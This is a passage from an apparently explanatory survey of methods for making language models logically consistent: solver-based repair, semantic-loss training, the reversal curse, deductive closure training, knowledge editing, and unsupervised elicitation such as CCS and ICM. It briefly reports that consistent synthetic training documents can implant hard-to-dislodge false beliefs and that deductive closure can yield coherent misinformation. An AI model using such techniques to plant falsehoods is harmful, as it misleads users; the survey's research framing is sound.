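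A capable solver can also lead the model to make a bad repair if its feedback contains too little information. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes a colouring puzzle that had no solution. The model weakened the rule about neighbouring items when the solver reported only that there was no answer, and it returned a colouring that violated the original puzzle's rules. When the solver named the rule responsible for the conflict, the model judged the rule correct, kept it, and correctly reported that the puzzle was impossible.

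Modern AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, have long-term memories similar to BeliefBank's stored answers. *LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses logical checks that take little compute to catch conflicts as new claims enter a memory shared by several agents, and calls a language model only for the harder cases. On a test with conflicting information, it chose the right claim 97% of the time, compared with 61% for the best method that only aggregated answers. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a more cautious system, which keeps both claims when the evidence doesn't favor either one. That system overwrote correct claims less often but also settled fewer conflicts.

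The reliability of each claim matters here as much as it did for Lewis's witnesses. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that, on a test with few contradictions, updating credences by Bayes' rule was no better than keeping the newest entry. On a test with many contradictions, updating did better once each observation came with an estimate of its reliability, based on how confidently the speaker had expressed it.

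Other researchers look for coherence as well as consistency. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) uses a language model to extract claims from an argument and link them with weights from −1 to 1 according to how well they fit together. An optimiser then divides the claims into accepted and rejected groups, trying to keep compatible claims together and conflicting claims apart. The score depends only on which claims are grouped together, so swapping the accepted and rejected groups would leave it unchanged. Something other than coherence has to determine which group is true, which is a simple case of the isolation objection to coherentism.

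### Questions outside the collected beliefs

A repair affects only the answers that pass through the solver. If BeliefBank changes "a whale is a fish" from true to false, the underlying language model still gives that statement a credence of 0.9. When prompted directly for a children's story about whales, the model may still describe them as having gills.

REFLEX builds a new network for every question, so its repaired answers to different questions can still contradict each other. BeliefBank stores Macaw's answers and can add relevant ones to later prompts. For example, Macaw wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but corrected this when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. Adding earlier answers to prompts without using the solver raised the F1 score from 69.3 to 79.5. With both the added answers and the solver, F1 reached 86.6 and consistency reached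 97.0%. But adding earlier answers can also spread mistakes. When the prompt included the answer that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw answered that a poodle is not a dog.

### Putting the rules into training

If training teaches a model to follow the rules, the solver is no longer needed at answering time, and the effects may reach questions that nobody collected. A common method is to add a penalty called the semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. It adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of answers that a rule allows and takes the negative logarithm. For the rule that fish have gills, with a credence of p in "fish" and q in "gills", only "fish without gills" is forbidden, so the loss is

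$$L = -\ln\bigl(1 - p(1-q)\bigr)$$

The original whale credences give the allowed combinations a total probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46 and a loss of 0.78. Training can reduce this loss by lowering p, the credence in fish, or raising q, the credence in gills. At these values, a small increase in q reduces the loss 1.5 times as much as an equal decrease in p. The penalty therefore pushes the model towards the same mistake that the solver made. With the mammal belief and its rule added, lowering the credence in fish reduces the loss fastest instead.

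Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, trained Macaw with this kind of loss on BeliefBank's rules and some facts with known answers. The trained model reached an F1 score of 96% and a consistency of 99%, while ConCoRD reached 91% on both. It also answered faster than ConCoRD because it needed no solver. However, it was trained on labelled facts, whereas ConCoRD used such facts only to tune its settings.

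The logical rules helped mainly when there were few labelled facts. Ordinary training on the same few facts gave an F1 score of only 3, because most of the facts were false and the model learned to answer "no" to nearly everything. When Calanzone and colleagues used 75% of the available training facts instead, ordinary training scored 97 and the logical loss scored 95, with equal consistency.

Training on one kind of rule can also damage another kind of consistency. Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, an old and small open model, in three ways:

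| Training | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency between a claim and its negation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 34% |
| Rules about negation only | 22 | 48% |
| Known facts and implications | 98 | 1% |
| All of these together | 75 | 82% |

The model trained on facts and implications was nearly perfect on BeliefBank's claims but almost always gave the same answer to a claim and its negation. Training on negation alone made the model more consistent and slightly less accurate. Combining facts, implications and negation gave the best overall results but reduced accuracy considerably. Some of the effect carried over to other subjects. The models trained on facts and implications, with or without negation, also followed chains of implication better in EntailmentBank, which they had not trained on.

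The semantic loss does not always help this much. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) reports that it had almost no effect on average when language models wrote the logical rules for other prediction tasks. It helped mainly on tightly constrained tasks such as sudoku, where the rules eliminate nearly every wrong answer.

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that such rules could replace ordinary pretraining. Ordinary pretraining can be written as a logical rule that every token in the text is a valid continuation of what came before. For a text of n tokens, this rule allows only one of the 2<sup>n</sup> ways to label the tokens valid or invalid, so it carries n bits of information. An implication between two claims allows three of the four combinations of true and false, so it carries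 only 0.415 bits. A rule that allows more combinations gives the model less to learn from, although the size of the effect also depends on the model and the data.

Richardson and colleagues did not train any models, but they tested pretrained ones and found that ordinary pretraining often fails to make them consistent. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 satisfied a rule about chains of categories better than chance in 81% of cases, while a version more than 40 times larger did so in only 40%. The larger model had become more confident in specific claims, such as that a golden retriever is a dog, than in broader ones, such as that it is a mammal. The test relied on which words were plausible continuations, and people may be more likely to write "dog", so the result need not mean that the model doubted the broader claim. Richardson and colleagues suggest that logical rules may be most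 useful for finding which examples a model can learn from. Deductive closure training uses logical inference to produce the examples themselves.

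## Deductive closure training: teaching a model the consequences of its beliefs

Suppose a language model is finetuned on a sentence saying that the British prime minister is now Rishi Sunak instead of Boris Johnson. The model should also change its answer about the prime minister's wife, from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty, but often it changes only its answer about the prime minister. Its old beliefs were out of date but agreed with each other, so in these cases learning something true makes the model less consistent.

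A set of beliefs is deductively closed if it includes everything that follows from it. Nobody can achieve this fully, because infinitely many claims follow from any single claim, but a model can get closer. Deductive closure training, a method from 2024, has a model write out the consequences of a claim, then trains it on both the claim and its consequences.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* how little a model infers while it is learning. They finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", with 30 wordings of each. When every wording of a fact put the description before the name, GPT-3 produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time. When every wording put the name first, it never did, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

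GPT-3 had also trained on other invented facts in both orders, so it had some chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. Language models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the failure comes from how they learn the fact in training rather than from the difficulty of the inference.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-4's answers about real people. It could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities tested, but when given the parent's name it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-3 experiment, because the researchers didn't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid answering questions about private individuals.

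One remedy is to change the order in which a model processes text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) studies models that fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. Deductive closure training keeps the same model and training objective but changes the training text.

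### What an ideal reasoner would change

The reverse of a fact follows from it with certainty, but most consequences of a new fact are only probable. Someone who studied at a school of architecture is more likely to be an architect, but it is hard to say by how much. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) built an artificial world in which such probabilities can be calculated exactly.

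They took people, places and other entities from the public database Wikidata and made some of their properties depend on others, such as occupation on place of education. A program wrote 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world, and the researchers trained a very small language model on them from scratch. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences, to serve as the ideal reasoner. Its probability that a person has a certain job is

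$$P(\text{job}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\,P(\text{school})$$

To take made-up numbers, suppose 70% of one school's graduates are politicians and 10% of another's. If new evidence raises the probability that someone graduated from the first school to 0.95, and lowers the probability that they graduated from the second to 0.05, the probability that they are a politician becomes 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67.

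Hase and colleagues then finetuned the language model on one changed fact at a time. One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's alma mater to San Salvador University, which in this world should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited model named the new university but did not update the occupation. When an edit should have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model agreed with the ideal reasoner on the edited fact 100% of the time but on the dependent fact 1% of the time. Its probabilities for the dependent facts were off by 0.59 on average, compared with 0.34 before the edits. It could also accept a sentence about where someone had studied without accepting the same sentence with "is true" added.

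The model had only 83 million parameters, and it apparently never learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean. It may also have memorised each person's occupation without learning that occupation depends on education, in which case it had no general rule to apply to the new school. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

They also list twelve open problems with editing models, some of which apply to any method that trains a model on consequences. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, the new fact doesn't settle whether both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from a third country. Tracing consequences also takes compute that an AI agent might better spend on its task. There is also little reason to expect a few steps of training on text prediction to make a model revise its beliefs rationally, since its earlier training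 never required it to revise anything.

### Why a training step leaves consequences behind

Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, give a geometric account of the problem. Each training step changes the model's weights by a small amount, Δθ. The score that the model gives to a statement q then changes by approximately

$$\Delta s(q) \approx \nabla s(q) \cdot \Delta\theta$$

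The gradient, ∇s(q), is the direction in which changing the weights raises the score of q fastest. If every step that raised a statement's score lowered its negation's score equally, the two gradients would point in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −1. Chang and colleagues found a similarity of about +0.85 in three open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. If the two gradients are equally long, a step along the gradient that raises the score of "the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937" by 1 also raises the score of "the Golden Gate Bridge did not open in 1937" by about 0.85.

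They also proved that no arrangement of gradients can make every step carry over correctly both to negations and to conclusions that combine two facts. A particular step can still get the consequences right, and one way to find such a step is to put the consequences into the training data.

### How the method works

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that models are often better at judging how claims are related than at judging whether the claims are true. A model that can't say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died may answer correctly if the prompt includes the years he lived, 1889 to 1977.

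The process begins with seed statements, which can come from a trusted source or from the model. For each seed, the model writes several statements that the seed implies and several that contradict it. An optional step prompts the model to check whether each relation holds, and discards the statement if the model isn't confident. Each statement then gets a credence based on how likely the model is to continue it with "true" or "false".

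Next, much as in REFLEX, a program chooses the consistent set of true/false labels with the highest product of credences. To be consistent, a set that labels the seed true must also label its implications true and its contradictions false. REFLEX chose labels anew for each question, whereas this method then trains the model on the statements labelled true. For fact-checking, it also trains the model to answer "false" to the rest.

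Here is an example with made-up credences. The seed is false, because Emperor Meiji died in 1912 and Japan has had emperors ever since.

| Statement | Role | Credence, case A | Credence, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meiji was the last emperor of Japan | Seed | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Japan has had no emperor since 1912 | Implication | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hirohito was emperor of Japan in 1940 | Contradiction | 0.8 | 0.6 |

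In case A, labelling the seed true forces the other two labels, for a score of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. If the seed is false, nothing follows about the other statements, so each can take its more likely label, for a score of 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. The program therefore labels the seed false, and all three labels are correct.

In case B, the model is more confident in the seed and less sure about Hirohito. Labelling the seed true now scores 0.114, and labelling it false scores 0.021. The program therefore labels the seed true and reverses the model's two correct judgements, so the model trains on three wrong labels that are consistent with one another.

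### When a model can learn from its own answers

Akyürek and colleagues proved that a model can become more accurate by training on text it wrote itself if two conditions hold. The conditions concern a question that the model generates from a seed, which is itself a question with an answer. First, the seeds that lead to the generated question must have a high enough chance of being correct. Second, seeing a correct seed must make the model sufficiently more likely to answer the generated question correctly.

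How much a correct seed must raise the chance of a right answer depends on how reliable the seeds are. Suppose the model answers the question correctly half the time, and 80% of the seeds are correct. A correct seed must then raise the chance of a right answer to at least 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, on average. If it raises the chance to 75%, the trained model will be right at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the time, even if incorrect seeds never lead to a right answer. But if only half of the seeds are correct, a correct seed would have to make the right answer certain. If the model already answers correctly more often than its seeds are correct, the second condition can't hold.

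The proof covers a simplified version of the method, with one implication per seed, unlimited seeds and no search for a consistent set of labels. In the theorem, accuracy improves because correct answers help with related questions, and consistency plays no part. Whether the search for consistency also improves accuracy has to be tested experimentally.

### What it did for Llama 2

All the experiments used Llama 2 7B. In the fact-checking test, the model wrote 93 different seed claims, then added implications and contradictions to make 586 statements. Training on these raised its accuracy on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims about people, places and things, from 71.7% to 83.5%. The training used no labelled data apart from a few examples in the prompts. Without the search for consistent labels, accuracy reached only 77.5%.

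It is less clear how much the implications and contradictions contributed. Training only on seeds to which the model gave a high credence reached 80.0%, and the difference from the full method was not statistically significant. So adding unchecked implications did not improve on training without implications, and adding checked ones may have helped somewhat.

Akyürek and colleagues also tested the model on 250 pairs of similar claims of which exactly one is true, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The full method reduced the share of pairs in which the model judged both claims true from 34.4% to 19.2%. The paper doesn't give the share judged both false, but we can work it out, because the accuracy figure counts any pair with two identical labels as half right:

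| Training | Both judged true | Both judged false | Both right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Seeds only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Contradictions | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% | 72.0% |
| Implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% | 73.0% |

Much of the apparent gain in consistency came from the model calling more claims false. With the full method, the share of pairs given the same label fell only from 52.8% to 46.8%. The version trained on contradictions without implications labeled both claims in a pair true least often, but it was no more accurate than the other versions.

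The method also did better than a repair at answering time, similar to REFLEX's, in which Llama 2 wrote the implications and contradictions of each test claim. The repair scored 77.7%, while training on statements derived from the unlabeled test claims scored 85.5%. Here too, the implications added little, since training only on related facts that the model had listed scored 84.5%.

### Spreading edits to their consequences

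The next test was closer to the prime minister example. It used MQuAKE, a set of invented changes to facts, with questions that combine a changed fact with others. The table shows the percentage of these questions that the model answered correctly after different numbers of edits:

| Method | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on the edits | 0.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| Looking up the edits in an external memory | 15.3 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
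| Training on implications | 20.0 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| Listing related facts first, then training on implications | 41.7 | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| Both kinds of implications | 30.0 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

Listing related facts helped because most of the questions require them. A model can't get from someone's new country to its currency unless it recalls the currency. But the 41.7% is a rough figure, since ten edits come with only 30 test questions. After 1,000 edits, no version exceeded 15.4%. The prompt for implications also included an example similar to the test questions. Its premise was the false claim that Stephen Hawking was born in Russia, and its implication was that the head of the country where he was born is Vladimir Putin. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice with this kind of question.

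Despite the method's name, most of the implications in a sample the researchers checked by hand were not deductions. Only 30% of the ordinary implications and 36% of those written after listing related facts followed strictly from the edit, although 78% and 69%, respectively, were plausible. One edit associated the basketball player Chauncey Billups with pesäpallo, a Finnish form of baseball, and the model inferred that Billups was born in Finland. That is a reasonable guess, but the method trains the model to treat it as a fact. The ideal reasoner in the experiment by Hase and colleagues would only have raised its credence that he was born there. Akyürek and colleagues suggest a version that uses probabilities instead of true/false labels, but they didn't test it.

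The method also weakened the reversal curse. After training on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", the model could name the child of a given parent 48.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% after ordinary finetuning. Its accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. The gains were much smaller for people and their descriptions, where reversed accuracy rose from 3.7% to 10.7% when the person came first in the training statements, and from 3.0% to 15.7% when the description came first.

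The implications the model generated sometimes included the reversed statement, which gave it the answer directly. The model reversed 22% of the statements about parents but only 6% of those that put a person before a description. Many other implications were trivial, such as that Jennifer Lawrence has a mother. A model trained this way has learned specific consequences of specific facts and will need the same training for each new fact.

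### Trusted seeds and the model's own

When the seeds come from a trusted source, the method fixes their labels as true and discards any generated statement that conflicts with them. This prevents false beliefs from outvoting a true seed, the way the seed in case B outvoted two true beliefs. The model can still draw a wrong conclusion from a true seed. Only this version of the method can teach the model about events after its training cutoff.

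When the model writes its own seeds, the method has no outside signal and can only rearrange what the model already believes. That was enough to improve fact-checking, where Llama 2's answers did not reflect everything it had learned. Its own seeds did slightly better than 20 labelled claims from the CREAK training set, which gave 80.6% accuracy. However, the labelled claims produced only 40 additional statements. Combining the two sets raised accuracy to 84.9%.

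Akyürek and colleagues warn that the method may perpetuate a model's false beliefs in some subjects without their tests detecting it. They also warn that someone could deliberately use it to make a model produce consistent falsehoods, and so better misinformation. Their results support the second warning, because the MQuAKE edits were false and the method made Llama 2 much better at reasoning from them. Slocum and colleagues later used varied, consistent documents to implant false beliefs that were hard to dislodge.

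### Training on implications since 2025

Later researchers have mostly used trusted text as the seed and tried to improve what the model writes about it. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) invented 75 news items with questions about their consequences. One item defined a new operation, "addiplication", as (x + y) × y, and a question asked for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Models with at least 3 billion parameters did well when the news was in the prompt but poorly when they were finetuned on it instead. Training a model on implications it had written helped. Training it on questions it had written, and on answers it gave with the news in its prompt, helped more. For larger models, this nearly closed the gap between finetuning and prompting in mathematics and coding.

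When Park and colleagues put the news item before the questions and answers in each training example, the model learned almost nothing. They think this is because the model could already predict the answers from the news item, so training did little to change the weights. Training on a textbook that states a definition before applying it might have the same problem.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write implications that are more useful as training data. Their system, SEAL, has a model write implications of a passage, trains a copy of the model on them, and tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the text. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to write implications like those that produced the most accurate copies. Qwen2.5-7B answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone,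 compared with 32.7% before. Adding implications it wrote before reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 39.7%, adding implications from the much larger GPT-4.1 raised it to 46.3%, and adding those it wrote after reinforcement learning raised it to 47.0%.

The known answers to the questions provide an outside signal that rewards implications for being useful to learn from, not for being consistent with one another. The questions came from SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are all phrases in the passage, so the results mainly show that implications help a model remember a text. They don't establish whether implications also help it reason from the text.

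A fixed set of prompts may work as well as a model trained to write the new text. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used seven prompts, one for implications and the others for formats such as case studies, discussions and a teacher's explanation. They applied these repeatedly to 200 SQuAD passages to generate up to 120 million tokens, about 4,000 times the length of the originals. At large scale, this matched or beat SEAL and several more complicated methods. They also found that models trained to write with reinforcement learning produce less varied text, so adding more of it helps less and less.

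Successive updates also damage what a model already knows. SEAL's accuracy on earlier passages fell gradually as it learned new ones. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reused SEAL's implications but trained the model to choose which of its layers to update, with a penalty for forgetting. This improved both learning and retention compared with ordinary sequential updates. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) followed chains of connected facts and found that updating even a single fact turned some correct answers wrong up to five links away, and that the long-range effects were more persistent in larger models.

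### Knowing a fact and reasoning from it

In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) went beyond listing a new fact's implications. They had the model write questions that require the fact as an intermediate step, then trained it to reproduce the reasoning of a copy that was given the fact. They report large improvements on multi-step questions with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B.

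*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found much smaller gains from this approach, using smaller models and harder questions. Suppose a model learns that a woman has become a citizen of Japan. The question "Who is the head of state of her country?" requires the new fact, but its answer doesn't appear in that fact. Shi tested 213 questions of this kind without letting the models reason in writing. After ordinary finetuning, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 30% correctly. After training on questions they had written themselves, they answered 34 to 38% correctly. They answered 51 to 54% correctly when they relied on the original facts from pretraining.

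Shi traced the failure to the model's internal activity at the phrase that stands for the country. In the middle layers, where the model starts to look up the head of state, this activity should resemble what the model produces when it reads the word "Japan". After Qwen2.5-7B was finetuned, the activity near the point where the lookup ends was closer to the new answer than to the old one in only 38% of the questions, up from 23% before. Replacing this activity with that of the correct country raised the finetuned model's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions from under 30% to about 55%. The other two models also improved, but reached only 35 to 51%. So the model could do the second step, but the first step was giving it the wrong country.

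Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

$$L = \frac{\lVert h - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

Here h is the activity in a chosen layer when the model being trained reads "the country of citizenship of" the woman, and e is the activity in the same layer when the original model reads "This is about Japan". A second penalty keeps the activity for other people's countries unchanged. With these additions, the three models answered 62 to 71% of the questions correctly, more than they did with facts learned in pretraining. LEGIBLE trained on no multi-step questions. It still had side effects. In Qwen2.5-7B, an edit preserved only 66% of the correct answers about the same kind of fact for other subjects, though ordinary finetuning preserved just 42%.

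This problem matters less for a model that reasons in writing, because it can name the country first and then the head of state. Shi's models recalled the new fact at least 97% of the time and 86 to 91% of the second facts. But the model has to use tokens to work out a consequence every time, and it must identify the new fact as relevant.

Even a model that always states the new fact may still accept the old one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes replacing an invented fact throughout a model's training data. The model soon stopped producing the old answer, but when asked to check each answer separately, it could accept both as correct, because its training data contained no statement that the old one was now wrong. Deductive closure training generates contradictions that could fill this gap, but when Akyürek and colleagues used it to update facts, they trained only on the new facts and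 their implications.

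## Internal coherence maximisation: labels chosen because they fit together

Deductive closure training improved Llama 2's fact-checking even when the model wrote its own seeds, because its answers did not reflect everything it had learned. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), a 2025 method, also tries to use such unexpressed knowledge. It takes a large set of questions with no answer key, searches for answers that a pretrained model can easily predict from one another, and trains the model on those answers.

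Researchers call this unsupervised elicitation because it is meant to draw out what a model already knows, without using labels from people. They want it for tasks that people can't judge reliably, where training on human text or ratings would teach the model people's mistakes. If true answers have some structure that false ones lack, researchers could train the model towards that structure instead.

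### Searching for truth inside a model

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for such a structure in the model's internal activity. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes/no question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It records the model's activity for each statement and subtracts the average for all statements with the same ending, so that what remains should not simply reflect the last word. It then trains a probe, without any labels, to turn this activity into a probability that the statement is true. The training minimises

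$$L = \bigl[p_{yes} - (1 - p_{no})\bigr]^2 + \min(p_{yes},\, p_{no})^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises low confidence. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.01.

Across five models and ten collections of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS was also less affected by misleading prompts. When the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

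However, the loss doesn't show which answers are true, because a consistent probe that gets every answer backwards scores just as well. Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever direction was more accurate, although they also suggested a way to choose the direction without labels.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss using any feature that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. The probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for one group, and does the reverse for the other, which makes its loss 0. The loss therefore can't distinguish the division by correct answer from any other.

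The proof shows that such probes exist, not that training will find them. To test whether it would, Farquhar and colleagues trained CCS probes on activity from Chinchilla, a large model from 2022, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each review, accuracy fell to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Many of the probes instead detected the added word perfectly. When the prompt mentioned what someone called Alice thought of the film, the probes detected her opinion.

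A standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the model's activity varies most made the same mistakes and did about 97 to 98% as well as CCS on the original tests. This suggests that both methods find whatever feature is most prominent in that activity, and that the consistency requirement contributes little.

### How ICM chooses labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement, that each label should be predictable from all the others. To measure this, they hide one label, show the pretrained model every other example with its label, and record the probability that the model gives to the hidden one. They repeat this for every example and add up the logarithms:

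$$M = \sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples})$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is an example and y<sub>i</sub> is its label. The sum M, called mutual predictability, is highest when the labels seem to follow a single concept that the model can recognise.

One of their examples has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The table shows four ways to label them, with made-up probabilities:

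| Claims labelled true | Probability of each label given the others | M | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.95 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Lying and cheating are more harmless | 0.80 | −0.89 | 0 |
| Honesty and cheating are more harmless | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 |
| All four claims | 0.97 | −0.12 | 2 |

Labels that rate lying and cheating as more harmless are consistent and follow a clear pattern, but they are backwards. They score lower than the correct ones because the model has already partly learned what "harmless" means. CCS has no equivalent way to determine which direction is right.

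Labelling all four claims true has the highest mutual predictability, because a model that sees "true" everywhere will expect "true" again. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty for contradictions, and its full score is

$$U = \alpha M - I$$

where I counts the contradictory pairs in both orders and α is a weight, usually 50 to begin with. In the table, this gives −10.3 for the correct labels and −10.1 for labelling everything true, so the penalty isn't quite enough. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score did leave many contradictions in practice. They therefore also repair each contradiction directly, by comparing all the consistent ways to label the two claims and keeping the one with the best score.

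ICM's rules for contradictions are simple. Two different answers to the same question can't both be right, and if response A is better than response B, then B isn't better than A. REFLEX needed a network of hundreds of claims and rules for a single question, whereas ICM relies on the model's predictions to capture most of the relations between answers.

ICM builds up a set of labels gradually, because trying every possible set would take far too long. It starts with eight examples that have random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes even if the score falls, which helps it escape from a poor set of labels that no single change would improve. Under the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61%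 chance of being kept at the start of the search but only a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. ICM can also relabel earlier examples, and it needs two to four steps per example on average.

### What training on these labels achieved

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three tasks. For TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, the model had to judge whether an answer was true. For GSM8K, it had to judge whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct. For Alpaca, it had to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. They used Llama 3.1 8B for the mathematics and the 70B version for the other tasks. The table shows the percentage of test questions that the models got right:

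| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the pretrained model directly | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| CCS | 63.0 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| Training on labels from GPT-4o | 81.9 | 75.1 | 65.2 |
| Training on labels from ICM | 90.9 | 77.0 | 68.0 |
| Training on the answer key or human labels | 92.0 | 78.1 | 65.5 |

On the first two tasks, ICM did nearly as well as training on the correct answers. On Alpaca, where the test labels were the majority opinion of four people, it did better than training on human labels that each reflected one person's opinion.

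They also wanted a task on which models clearly outperform people, and chose guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time on 100 test pairs. A model using ICM's labels was right 80% of the time, as was a model using the true labels, which came from the bloggers' self-reported gender. People's labels would have been a poor guide for this model, because people can't do the task well.

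In the largest test, Wen and colleagues trained a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They first used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. Because these examples were too long to fit in one prompt, they used a variant that trains the model on most of the labels and has it relabel the rest. They then trained a reward model, which scores responses, on the labels and used it to train the chatbot through reinforcement learning. They trained a second chatbot the same way on Anthropic's high-quality human labels. The two did equally well on average, though the ICM chatbot did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another reward model judged both chatbots, so the comparison doesn't directly measure how accurate or useful they were.

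Wen, Ankner and colleagues' *Unsupervised Elicitation* describes an earlier version of the test that used the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that version, ICM's chatbot beat the one trained with human labels, so good human labels seem to have helped the stronger model more. On two of the hardest sets of test questions for reward models, a Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66% accuracy, while most of the others scored close to chance.

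Wen and colleagues designed a task to be impossible for ICM. They imagined someone who prefers poems that mention the sun, and used ICM to pick the better poem in each pair without telling the model about this preference. ICM did no better than guessing, because it relies on ideas the model already has, and the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

### Was coherence responsible?

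Wen and colleagues tested whether ICM's labels worked only because most of them were right. They made other sets of labels that were equally accurate but had errors in random places. Models given these labels as examples did substantially worse than models given ICM's.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same for predicting the values of particular groups. One of their tests asked how most people in a given country would answer a survey question. Llama 3.1 70B was right 71.7% of the time when the examples in its prompt were labelled by ICM, and 71.2% when they had the true answers. Scrambling the errors in ICM's labels, while keeping the same number, lowered accuracy by about eight points, to the level the model reached with no examples. ICM helped a lot for Turkey and Jordan, but it made no significant difference for Nigeria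 and Russia, and made the predictions for Brazil worse. With a small model, OLMo-3-7B, ICM made the results worse on three of the four tests.

These comparisons show that random errors do more damage than ICM's errors, but they don't show that coherent errors are harmless. ICM's mistakes may mostly be borderline cases, which would leave the concept clear. Random mistakes include obvious ones that make it unclear what the labels mean. A further test could use labels with the same number of errors, all following one false rule. Krestnikov's small models did not favour true solutions over consistently false ones, which is a reason to expect that such errors would do harm.

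Much simpler methods work about as well as ICM. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried bootstrapping. They asked a model to label some examples, put those labels in a prompt while it labelled more, and repeated this with the new labels, correcting contradictions after each round. With examples in the prompt, this closed 83 to 100% of the gap between asking the model directly and giving it examples with true labels. With further training, it closed 91 to 99% of the equivalent gap.

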